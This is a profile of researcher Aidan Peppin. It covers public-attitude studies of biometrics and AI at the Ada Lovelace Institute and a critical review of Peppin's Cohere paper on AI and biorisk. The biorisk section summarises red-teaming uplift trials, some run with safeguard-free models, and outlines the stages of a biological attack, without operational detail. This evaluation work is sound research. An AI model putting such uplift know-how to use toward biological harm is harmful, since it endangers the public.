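# Aidan Peppin: research on public attitudes to AI and policy work at Cohere

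## Education, posts and collaborators

Aidan Peppin is a social researcher based in Britain who has studied public attitudes to data and artificial intelligence (AI). From 2019 Peppin worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research institute that studies how data and AI affect people and society. Peppin later worked on AI policy at Cohere, a Canadian company that develops large language models, mainly for businesses and governments. These models learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language.

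At Ada, Peppin and colleagues asked members of the public what they wanted from AI, and interviewed people at AI companies about whether the public had any say there. Peppin later wrote about the risks of AI while working at Cohere, an AI company with a stake in how governments regulate the technology. There, Peppin's subjects shifted from public opinion to whether AI could help someone cause biological harm and why AI systems are less safe in some languages than in others.

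Peppin's earlier work was in public participation, which gives members of the public a say in how companies and governments design or govern a technology. Peppin has done both surveys, which are quicker and mostly capture what people think without much preparation, and public deliberation, in which a group of people learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations.

### From drama to sociology and health data

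Peppin's first degree was in Drama. The topic there, according to Lancaster University's *DSI Wednesdays Lunch Time Talk* (2022), the notice of an online talk that Peppin gave that May, was how the stories people tell about science and technology affect the way they perceive and design them. (The university misspelt the name as "Pippen" in the title, which is worth knowing for anyone searching.)

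Peppin then did an MSc in Sociology at the London School of Economics, followed by research and policy work at Wellcome, a global health charity, on the social and ethical issues that data and AI raise in health. Peppin gives this order in MyData's *Aidan Peppin*, a first-person speaker profile for a 2020 conference on personal data.

The public profiles don't give dates for either degree or for when Peppin started at Wellcome. In 2022, the Lloyd's Register Foundation profile *Aidan Peppin* credited Peppin with more than six years of research on public attitudes and participation, which suggests that the research career began around 2016. The same profile lists nuclear power, health data and AI as subjects, and Lancaster University's notice adds bridges and bikes. So AI was at first one of several technologies Peppin studied, and the common theme was how people relate to them.

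### The Ada Lovelace Institute, from August 2019

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with help from Wellcome and other organisations, and provides its core funding. The institute publishes research to influence policy but does not regulate or sell AI, so its standing depends on the quality of its evidence and its independence from the companies it writes about.

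Peppin joined in August 2019, according to Lancaster University. In 2020 Peppin was a Researcher and wrote for MyData of being "a qualitative social scientist", meaning one who works more from what people say in interviews and discussions than from counts. Peppin was already leading projects to find out what people thought of new technologies, bring a wider range of voices into debates about data and AI, and study effects in particular areas such as health and biometrics (the use of bodily features such as faces to identify people).

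By May 2022 Peppin was a Senior Researcher. Lancaster University credited Peppin with leading the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which was a public deliberation, and a survey on inequalities in digital health. The talk was titled *Who cares what the public think?*, and its abstract summarizes the argument behind this part of Peppin's career. The argument is that AI systems increasingly affect people who have little control over the systems' design and use. When the effects are harmful or go against what people hope for or expect, trust in the systems erodes, along with the "social license" they need to operate. Participation is meant to help by bringing in those hopes and expectations earlier.

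That is partly a claim about fairness and partly a prediction about trust. People may deserve a say in a system even if having one does nothing for their trust in it, and a company might win trust without listening to anyone. Like much writing on participation, the abstract does not separate the claim from the prediction.

Peppin became Public Participation & Research Lead, apparently later in 2022; Lloyd's Register Foundation used that title. The change may have been a promotion, a new name for the team, or both, as in May 2022 Peppin had spoken of working in the Ada Lovelace Institute's "Public Engagement team". The institute describes the work under the newer name in *Public Participation & Research*, and presents it as central to everything else the institute does. Its reasoning is that AI now affects decisions about benefits, healthcare, recruitment and proof of identity, while people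 from diverse backgrounds are often missing from the discussion.

In the 2022 post, Peppin had reviewed the literature on public attitudes to data and was running a UK-wide poll of attitudes to AI with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Peppin also sat on the advisory boards of Living With Data, a University of Sheffield research project, and a public dialogue about using data for the public good. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, ran the dialogue with Administrative Data Research UK, which opens up government records to researchers. Advisers to such projects comment on the design but do not usually produce the findings, so these projects do not count as Peppin's own research.

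### Cohere and its research lab

Two papers help date Peppin's move to Cohere. A June 2023 paper on public participation inside AI companies lists Peppin at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and a December 2024 paper on AI and biological risk lists Peppin at Cohere For AI, the company's research lab. The earlier date is less reliable as a limit, because academic papers take months to appear and authors often keep the affiliation they had when they did the work. Peppin may already have left the institute when the June 2023 paper came out.

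The lab is older than its name. In 2017 a group of friends and classmates started "for.ai", a loose collaboration that let newcomers to AI research work with experienced people. Two of the founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, went on to co-found Cohere. By the account of Cohere Labs, the company revived the group as Cohere For AI in June 2022, this time as a dedicated research lab with a community around it, and renamed it Cohere Labs in April 2025. (Gomez, now Cohere's chief executive, shares only a first name with Peppin.)

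It is not clear how separate the lab was from the company. The University of Edinburgh's Edinburgh Futures Institute, which has Cohere as a partner in a doctoral training centre, described Cohere For AI as a registered non-profit that the company had established. Cohere Labs now calls itself Cohere's research lab. It charges nothing for its programmes, includes computing resources in some of them, and gives academic and civic groups free access to Cohere's models, so the company is the obvious source of its money. For readers of Peppin's later papers, this dependence probably matters more than the lab's legal form. The lab published openly, but it is not independent of Cohere in the way that Ada is independent of AI companies.

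Cohere's research lab did mainly technical work. In a statement to the US Senate, Cohere listed the lab's research topics as model evaluation, interpretability (how well people can understand a model's inner workings), traceability and fairness. The company reported more than 25 papers over the previous year and a community of over 1,500 independent researchers in 107 countries. Cohere Labs now reports 4,500 members from 150 countries. Peppin was a social scientist working on policy among machine-learning researchers.

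Peppin's title appears as Policy & Responsible AI Lead in the listing for Cohere Labs' *AI & Technical Governance Series*, a set of recorded conversations between Peppin and guests from industry, government, universities and civil society. Its topics include how to turn research findings into policy, and how to design safety tests that cover the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the model. In one session, Peppin discussed "Tangible trustworthiness for AI systems" with Bran Knowles, a professor of sociotechnical systems at Lancaster University, and Shahar Avin, then a senior research associate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which also posted the listing. Trustworthiness had also been the theme of the Lancaster talk in 2022.

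The listing is undated but uses the name Cohere For AI throughout, which suggests that the session took place before the name changed in April 2025.

Peppin's current role is harder to establish than the earlier ones. The last documented title is Policy & Responsible AI Lead, from before April 2025. The last documented date at Cohere is May 2025, when a paper on AI safety across languages listed Peppin's affiliation as "Cohere". The lab's change of name from "Cohere For AI" to "Cohere Labs" would not explain that affiliation, so Peppin may have moved from the lab to the main company by then, but an affiliation line is weak evidence of a move.

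In September 2026 Cohere signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the combined firm will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed regulators' approval at that point, according to Potter (2026) in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*. In October Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that Cohere was valued at C$35.7 billion, including the new money, and had 300 customers, among them banks and telecoms companies. The companies of Schwarz Group, a European retailer, lead the round. The chipmaker Nvidia is also investing, and the Canadian government has agreed to invest up to US$1.14 billion.

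Peppin's papers from 2024 and 2025 predate the new investors and were not influenced by them. Cohere's future publications on regulation could be, since one of the governments that writes AI rules will also own part of the company.

### Collaborators

Andrew Strait was Peppin's colleague at the Ada Lovelace Institute and co-author on the June 2023 paper, which is based on interviews with people at AI companies. Strait also co-authored the December 2024 paper on biological risk, by which time Peppin had left Ada.

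According to MIT Sloan Management Review's profile *Andrew Strait*, Strait first worked at Google as a legal operations specialist, developing rules for moderating hate speech, terrorist content and other material on its platforms. Strait then worked at Google DeepMind as an ethics and policy researcher, managing the company's internal ethics initiatives and overseeing its outside partnerships. At Ada, Strait became an associate director responsible for emerging technologies and industry practices. The profile is undated, so Strait may have changed jobs since it was written.

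Sara Hooker led Cohere For AI while Peppin worked there, and co-wrote both the biological-risk paper and the multilingual paper of May 2025. Hooker, who was vice president of research at Cohere, came to the lab from Google Brain, Google's former AI research group, where Hooker studied the interpretability, efficiency, fairness and robustness of models. An earlier venture was Delta Analytics, a non-profit that connects technical specialists with organisations that lack their skills, according to AI Engineer's *Sara Hooker*.

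The best-known project of those years was Aya, which built language models for languages that the leading models handled badly. More than 3,000 researchers from 119 countries took part. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the project had launched about two years earlier. One of its models covers 101 languages, over half of which Cohere Labs classes as previously underserved. Hooker championed Aya, and it began while Peppin was probably still at Ada, judging by the June 2023 paper. Peppin's later writing on language and safety draws on this setting, but Peppin should not be credited with the models.

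Hooker is also known for arguing against the idea that AI improves mainly by getting bigger. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, described a recent paper in which Hooker argued that smaller models with better training can outperform much larger ones. This matters for policy because some governments decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them, and if size is a poor guide to what a model can do, it is also a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

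Hooker has since left Cohere and founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, formerly Cohere's senior director of inference (the running of models once they are trained). BetaKit covered the start-up's launch in *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. Adaption Labs aims to build models that keep learning from use without expensive retraining, and it had raised US$50 million by February 2026. Hooker is its chief executive and, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sara Hooker*, also advises the forum on artificial general intelligence and data.

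Marzieh Fadaee, another co-author of the multilingual paper, took over as head of Cohere Labs in September 2025, after a decade of research on machine translation. In an interview for World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem* (2026), Fadaee argued that a single average across languages hides the ones in which a model does worst. Julia Kreutzer, a researcher at the lab, also co-wrote the multilingual paper with Peppin.

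## Surveys, public deliberation and interviews at the Ada Lovelace Institute

### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition and surveyed the UK public about it. Most people wanted tighter limits, but the survey could not show which uses people would accept, or why, once they knew more about the technology. To find out, Ada set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a public deliberation that ran from February to October 2020. Peppin led the work and wrote the final report, *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), with contributions from his colleagues Reema Patel and Imogen Parker. Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that runs public dialogues, recruited the members and led the discussions. Ada chose the evidence and the speakers, and analysed what people said.

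Ada wanted 60 members, half from around Bristol and half from around Manchester, partly so that the group wouldn't be made up of Londoners. A market research agency looked for a spread of ages, ethnicities, incomes, jobs and attitudes to data, and members were paid for each workshop. Some dropped out when the pandemic arrived and Ada replaced them. In the end, 50 people took part in most of the workshops. Ada also ran three smaller groups, for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, because biometric systems often work worse for them or affect them more. These groups suggested topics before the main workshops and commented on the findings afterwards.

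Peppin said the workshops totalled 60 hours. That figure probably combines both groups, since the original plan gave each group three weekends of six-hour days, or 36 hours a person. Members considered news articles, research and company material, and questioned speakers from the Metropolitan Police, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the digital identity company Yoti and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator. Lockdown interrupted the process in March 2020, and the groups finished it on Zoom that autumn.

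Ada had already called for a moratorium, so it had a stake in the Council's conclusions and could have biased them unintentionally through its choice of evidence. It had an oversight group check the balance of the material, and outside consultants evaluated the process. The oversight group included people from the Metropolitan Police, Yoti and the ICO, who also spoke to the Council. Users and sellers of the technology therefore had some influence over the design, which makes it harder to argue that Ada biased the evidence against them.

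Members judged biometrics mostly by purpose and by who benefited. Few were bothered by using a fingerprint to withdraw money from the bank, but many more were bothered by police scanning faces in the street. They disagreed about a gym that had replaced its membership cards with facial recognition. One member liked not having to remember a card, and another thought the small convenience was a poor reason to give a gym such personal data.

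Members found consent a harder question. They wanted people to be able to opt in, but recognised that opting in means little when a camera covers a public place, and that criminals would opt out of police systems if everyone were allowed to. Some concluded that broad public approval might be enough for uses in public health and safety, while shops and gyms should offer each person a choice.

They also heard that many facial recognition systems make more mistakes with Black and Asian faces. One young Black man said "people like me get stopped for no reason" and feared the technology would reinforce this. Some speakers then asked what would happen if the systems were completely accurate, since that would also make them better tools for surveillance. Most members thought complete accuracy would change little, because they would want safeguards either way.

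At the end, members split into small groups and wrote recommendations, 30 by the Ada Lovelace Institute's count. They include a Biometrics Act with penalties up to prison, an independent body that licenses uses, opt-in consent for private companies, and no large-scale roll-out until the laws are in place. Some conflict. One would require 99% accuracy for police systems and at least 95% elsewhere, while another would require 100%. The Institute did not ask the whole Council to agree on a shared list, so nobody can tell how many of the 50 members supported any one recommendation.

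Peppin then grouped the recommendations under legislation, independent oversight and minimum standards. This part of the report includes some of Ada's own advice. Many members wanted a single regulator with real power, and Peppin argued that it would be more practical to expand the existing office of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner than to create a new one.

A deliberation like this can show what people think after learning about a subject, and why. It is a poor guide to what the wider public thinks now, partly because the members have learned things that most people haven't. A later survey for the ICO found that 63% of respondents felt comfortable with police using facial recognition. This is compatible with the views of the Council, whose members were divided on policing and mainly wanted rules, but a minister could get a different impression from each.

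In November 2022 the ICO asked the Council's members about plans for regulating biometric data, as Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes. The thirty people who took part thought the regulator had made progress but doubted that it could enforce its guidance, according to Biometric Update's *UK Citizens Biometrics Council says ICO guidance is a step*. Ada also credits the Council with informing the EU's AI Act and a UK data bill, though this is Ada's account of its own influence. The comprehensive law that members wanted had not been passed by May 2025, when Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* described a patchwork of legislation.

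### From a review of attitudes to data to a survey on AI

Peppin's next large piece of work, *Who cares what the public think?* (2022), reviewed other people's research on what the UK public thinks about regulating data. The government was rewriting its data policy at the time. A draft was the starting point for an invitation-only roundtable in March 2022. Connected by Data (2022), a group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data, listed the roundtable's questions as what researchers know about attitudes to data regulation, what is missing, and how they could fill the gaps together.

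One conclusion that Ada drew from this work is that people's concerns don't simply come from ignorance, so raising awareness won't necessarily raise trust. A review can show that several studies point the same way, which is more reassuring than a single poll. It also inherits the weaknesses of the questions in those studies. (Ada published a similar review about AI the following year, *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), but gave Anna Colom as the contact for it, not Peppin.)

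Many surveys asked about AI in general, though few people can define the term. In *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute instead asked about 17 specific uses, from unlocking a phone to autonomous weapons, and described each one before asking for opinions.

The polling firm Kantar drew the sample from a panel of 24,673 adults in Great Britain whom it had recruited at random. Random recruitment avoids the main problem with opt-in polls, though people who agree to join a panel may still differ from those who refuse. In November and December 2022, 4,010 people completed the survey, 252 of them by telephone. Each person answered questions about nine of the 17 uses, which kept the survey to about 20 minutes, so most results for a single use come from about 2,000 people.

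Opinion depended heavily on how AI was used. While 88% thought AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan would be beneficial, 72% were concerned about driverless cars. Many people saw both benefits and risks in the same technology, and 56% worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the cancer tool. Only 19% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits, although it can affect a person's income.

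The survey also gave some support to Peppin's review. People who had heard of a health or science use were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns, but people who had heard of targeted advertising were less likely to think so. This is only a correlation, and people may know more about a technology because they already like it. Still, it is some evidence against the view that a good information campaign would make public concern disappear.

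In the survey, 86% thought police facial recognition beneficial, and only 15% ticked a box to say that it would discriminate more than police officers do. The Council, by contrast, spent much of its time on discrimination. Members had heard evidence about error rates, and Ada had made sure that people from the affected groups took part. The 2022 survey had just 90 Black respondents, too few for reliable comparisons.

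Peppin is one of the 2022 survey report's eight named authors, five from Ada and three from the Turing Institute. Researchers at the London School of Economics also gave substantial help. The credits don't list individual contributions.

### Did demand for regulation grow?

The two institutes ran a second wave of the survey in October and November 2024 and published the results in March 2025. Roshni Modhvadia and Tvesha Sippy wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, *How do people feel about AI?*. Peppin, who had moved to Cohere by then, does not appear in the credits. The survey asked 3,513 people about eight uses of AI, including six from the first wave and two new ones, large language models and mental health chatbots.

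The researchers oversampled people with low incomes or few digital skills, as well as Black and Asian people, then weighted the results to match the population. They found that 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public. They had wanted 380 Black respondents but reached only 198, and the whole panel had only 353 Black members.

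| Share of respondents | Britain, late 2022 | UK, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations | 62% | 72% |
| More comfortable if they could appeal to a human against an AI decision | 59% | 65% |
| Concerned about AI that assesses welfare eligibility | 44% | 59% |
| Concerned about driverless cars | 72% | 75% |
| Think AI that assesses cancer risk is beneficial | 88% | 86% |

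The best-known result is the ten-point rise in the top row. Chance alone can't explain it. If both waves were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 4,010 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 3,513) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.1 points, so the rise would lie between roughly 8 and 12 points. The real margin is wider, because weighting makes a sample less precise. But even if weighting doubled the variance of both estimates, the margin would only grow to about three points.

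It is harder to tell whether the two waves measured the same thing. The second wave added Northern Ireland, but this can't have affected the figure much, because only 4% of respondents lived there. Even if all of them had chosen laws and regulations, the figure for the rest of the UK would still be about 71%.

The question was at least very similar in 2022 and 2024. In 2022, people could pick as many answers as they liked from a list of things that would make them feel more comfortable about the use of AI. The second report paraphrases the 2024 question and plots the answers beside those from 2022. Before reaching the question, respondents in 2024 read a new definition of AI, which mentioned generating text, images, music and video, and answered questions about chatbots instead of robot vacuum cleaners and climate simulations. They also belonged to a different panel, run by the National Centre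 for Social Research.

People in the second wave may also have simply ticked more boxes. The share who chose less human error as a benefit of AI in cancer detection rose from 53% to 64%, although slightly fewer people rated the technology as beneficial overall. For police facial recognition, the share who chose speed as a benefit rose from 77% to 89%. If a different panel or questionnaire layout encouraged more ticks, it would have raised the figure for laws and regulations too. But extra ticking can't fully explain the results, because the shares choosing the main benefits of driverless cars hardly changed, and concern about welfare assessments rose by 15 points on a rating scale, which had no extra boxes to tick.

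Modhvadia and Sippy treat comparisons between the waves as indicative of a trend rather than conclusive, which seems right. Support for regulation probably grew, but the data can't show that it grew by exactly ten points. The data also can't show that any individual changed their mind, because each wave surveyed different people.

ChatGPT came out two weeks after the first wave began, so most people first heard of large language models between the two surveys. By late 2024, 61% had heard of them and 40% had used one. The public remains wary of AI despite using it more. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly for privacy and security reasons (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026).

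### Interviews about participation at AI companies

Surveys and deliberations can show companies and governments what people want, but companies can ignore the findings. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Peppin and three colleagues, Lara Groves, Andrew Strait and Jenny Brennan, studied what happens inside AI companies. For *Going public* (2023), they interviewed nine people who worked at such companies and three outside experts. Groves led the hour-long interviews, with support from Peppin and Brennan.

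Groves then coded the transcripts, labelling passages by topic to find ideas that recurred across interviews. The first pass produced 71 codes. Groves merged those that overlapped, such as "building rapport" and "relationship building", and reworked some that were too broad. That left 56, which the team sorted into six themes: conditions inside the company, commercial pressures, conditions across the industry, social and moral concerns, the purpose of participation, and the methods. The team set no minimum for how often an idea had to appear, so the analysis can show how a barrier works in someone's experience but not how common it is.

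The interviewees liked public participation. Some thought companies owed it to society, and one thought it was good business because it leads to products that people want. They described several things that stood in the way:

- It costs time and money before the company gets anything back, and many AI staff have no training in social science or community work.
- Nobody has clear responsibility for it. Staff tend to start projects on their own, with little reward, and may not know that another team has tried the same thing.
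- Staff worry about exploiting people, or using them for publicity. One interviewee remembered an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.
- Companies have little reason to publish what they did, since competitors could copy it and critics could attack it.
- General-purpose systems are hard to discuss. One company brought members of the public together to talk about AI models in broad terms, and the exercise lacked focus.

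The last of these has probably become more important since, because large language models have so many uses. It is much harder for people to say what they want from a model that could sort job applications, write essays or give medical advice than from a tool that only sorts job applications.

Groves and colleagues used Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation to judge how much influence the methods offered. The ladder, which Arnstein devised in 1969 for public planning, has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, grouped into non-participation, tokenism and citizen power. The researchers put surveys in the lowest group, consultation and user testing in the middle, and citizens' juries and cooperatives at the top. Most interviewees listed methods they had heard of but not used. They mentioned consultation most often, usually with experts rather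 than the public.

The ladder is useful because it focuses on who gets to decide, but sorting methods by name can mislead. A citizens' jury gives people power only if someone has promised to act on its verdict. This scheme would count Ada's own survey as non-participation and the Citizens' Biometrics Council as citizen power, although the Council could only make recommendations.

Groves and colleagues concluded that AI companies take a piecemeal approach, which gives participants no decision-making power and has little lasting effect on the company. They based this on only 12 interviews. The team sent 47 personal invitations and posted on two message boards, and another 12 people declined outright, a couple of them because of burnout. All the interviewees worked for organisations in North America or Europe, and many already had an interest in the subject or knew the researchers.

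A sample of enthusiasts should overstate how common participation is, because they are the people most likely to know about it. The researchers reasoned that if even this group could describe few projects, there were probably few to describe. The argument is fair, but their own findings weaken it. If teams don't know what other teams are doing, one employee can't speak for a large company, and some may have kept quiet about commercially sensitive work. There were also public exceptions, as Google DeepMind had worked with the Royal Society of Arts on a citizens' jury and Meta had held citizens' assemblies on climate misinformation. The conclusion about participants' power is better supported than the one about the number of projects, because the researchers report no case in which participants could overrule a company.

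AI companies have consulted the public more visibly since those interviews. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. OpenAI funded ten outside teams that year to test ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. Both projects dealt with general-purpose models, which the interviewees had found hard to discuss with the public, though each company still decided what to do with the answers.

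## A review of the evidence on AI and biological risk

At Cohere, Peppin, who had previously studied public attitudes to AI, worked on a review of the publicly available evidence on whether AI increases biorisk, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Biorisk is the risk that a biological agent, released by accident or on purpose, harms people, animals or the environment. The team ran no experiments, but wanted to know whether existing evidence justified the attention biorisk was getting from governments and AI companies, which had begun testing models for it.

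Peppin was the first of 13 authors, who included Hooker and Strait. Seven of the 13 worked at universities, two at Ada, three at Cohere and one at Mistral AI, a French AI company. Cohere and Mistral sell general-purpose language models and could gain if regulators worried less about these models, so the reasoning deserves a careful check, even though most of the authors worked elsewhere.

### Two questions and two threat models

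The team asked whether the threat models were sound and whether the methods for testing them were robust. A threat model describes who could cause a harm, how, and with what help. Both questions matter because a plausible threat model can go untested, and even a careful test can have little to do with real attacks.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) covers two threat models. In the first, a large language model helps someone find information and plan an attack. In the second, someone uses biological tools, which are AI models trained on biological data for tasks such as predicting protein structures, to design a new harmful agent or make an existing one more harmful. The final version, published at an academic conference in June 2025, explains that the paper covers these two because people in AI policy discussed them most and because covering more would have taken more than one paper.

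For language models, the team focused on uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what their existing tools allow. If the person could have got the same help from a search engine, the uplift is zero, however alarming the model's answer looks.

### What the four studies could show

The paper's main table lists four studies of language models, by Soice and colleagues, the research organisation RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. The studies used red teaming, in which people act as attackers to see how far a system will help them.

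| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 model card, 2024 | Not given | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

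Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make very dangerous agents accessible to people with little training. But all the students in their study used a language model, so nobody can tell how much they would have found without one. RAND addressed this by randomly assigning teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four studies, so a flaw in its methods could affect most of the evidence.

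Peppin and colleagues took the evidence to suggest that access to information through current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. That conclusion is stronger than the studies support, because a result that is not statistically significant may mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 20% succeed when they also have AI. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

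n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196.

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So a study would need about 200 people per group, or 400 in total, to detect a doubling of the success rate. With 50 per group, it would have about a 29% chance of detecting the doubling.

RAND used scores, which carry more information than a pass or fail. Even with scores, two groups of 50 have 80% power to detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.56 standard deviations, and analysing experts and students separately would halve the groups. RAND graded the plans of whole teams, so it had fewer than 45 results to compare.

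The table's caption has a related mistake. It says every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance for Claude 3 as unclear. The paper is more careful elsewhere. It mentions the small samples and concludes that the literature "does not support the notion" that current language models can significantly increase biorisk, which was a fair reading in 2024.

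Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The paper's conclusion opens with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on people who think AI is dangerous. A regulator could reasonably put it on developers instead, because ignoring a real danger of this kind might do far more harm than testing for one that doesn't exist.

### The rest of the chain

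The paper's better argument, which doesn't depend on the size of these studies, is that information helps mainly in the early stages of an attack. Someone has to form the intention, develop an idea, turn it into a physical agent, test it and release it. The later stages take equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. The authors cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They found no study that connected better information from a language model with success in the later stages.

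This is a good reason to think that the overall risk may stay low even when a chatbot answers biology questions well. It is a weaker reason to think that AI adds little to the risk. If every stage must succeed, and the chances are independent, the chance of a successful attack is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Doubling any one of these probabilities doubles P, however small the others are. The increase is negligible only if another stage is nearly impossible for the people AI would help. Help with planning may make no difference to a novice with no laboratory, but it could matter a lot to a trained person who needed only that help.

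Biosecurity researchers also disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, argued that the term lumps together very different skills. Novices can learn routine laboratory work in weeks or months, while expert judgement often takes years. If an attack needs only routine skills, an attacker's inexperience gives little protection.

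Jia and colleagues were replying to a common argument, not to Peppin's paper in particular. No one seems to have published a rebuttal of that paper.

For biological tools, the team had no experiments with people to review, so it relied on the tools' known weaknesses. For some drug-design work, protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold were less useful than structures found by experiment. Training data for such tools is expensive and often proprietary, so the team expected slow, uneven progress. It thought the tools would mainly help states and other skilled users, and it knew of no case in which someone had used one to cause real harm. These observations are sensible, but poor performance in drug design is only indirect evidence about misuse, which may require different capabilities.

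### Recommendations and computing thresholds

Peppin and colleagues recommended that researchers and governments study the whole chain, instead of only testing what a model knows about biology. They also recommended concentrating on models built or adapted for biological work, rather than on all general-purpose models, and putting effort into precise threat models and well-controlled tests before relying on assessments or making them compulsory. They added that dismissing AI's potential to increase biorisk "would be irresponsible", and described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

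They also criticised rules that use the computing power spent on training to decide which models get extra scrutiny, partly for Hooker's reason that small models can match larger ones. Biological tools also need much less computing power than the leading language models, so a threshold designed for language models would miss them. A 2023 White House order had set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Peppin and colleagues pointed out that developers could easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data. President Trump later rescinded the order, and in the final version of the paper they directed the criticism at the EU's AI Act instead.

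The criticism is a good argument against treating computing power as a measure of danger, but a weaker one against using computing power as a first filter to choose which models to test, because a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before anyone can test it. The filter would still let most small biological tools through.

### Trials with newer models

Stronger systems had appeared by the time the paper reached its final version. That version reported that OpenAI had rated deep research, its system for long research tasks, as medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The paper still concluded that current models posed no immediate risk.

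Three months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described planning trials much like RAND's. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude, Anthropic's language model, without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic noted that a similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and attributed the change to better models.

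This result makes the paper's finding on information a poor guide to models released after the paper. RAND may still have been right about the models of 2023. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes early controlled studies as finding only limited evidence of uplift. The result also doesn't undermine the argument about the chain, since the participants only produced plans.

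Language models have produced large gains on digital work. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 people without a scientific background for written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for coding tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Because there were so few participants, the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact multiple.

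The most direct test of the chain argument took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had leading language models without safety filters. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks, three of which made up the main test. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

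That supports Peppin and colleagues on the important point that good answers on a screen do not automatically lead to success in a laboratory. But the result has the same weakness as the studies from 2024 when used as evidence that language models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. A doubling would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large fall and a more than twofold rise.

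Other results from the trial suggest modest uplift. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with language models had a higher completion rate than those without. On one of the easier tasks, 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

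Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory work better by watching than by reading. Bad advice was also a problem. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to review the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. At a step that people could complete on a computer, the original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having chosen correctly, but the reanalysis found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

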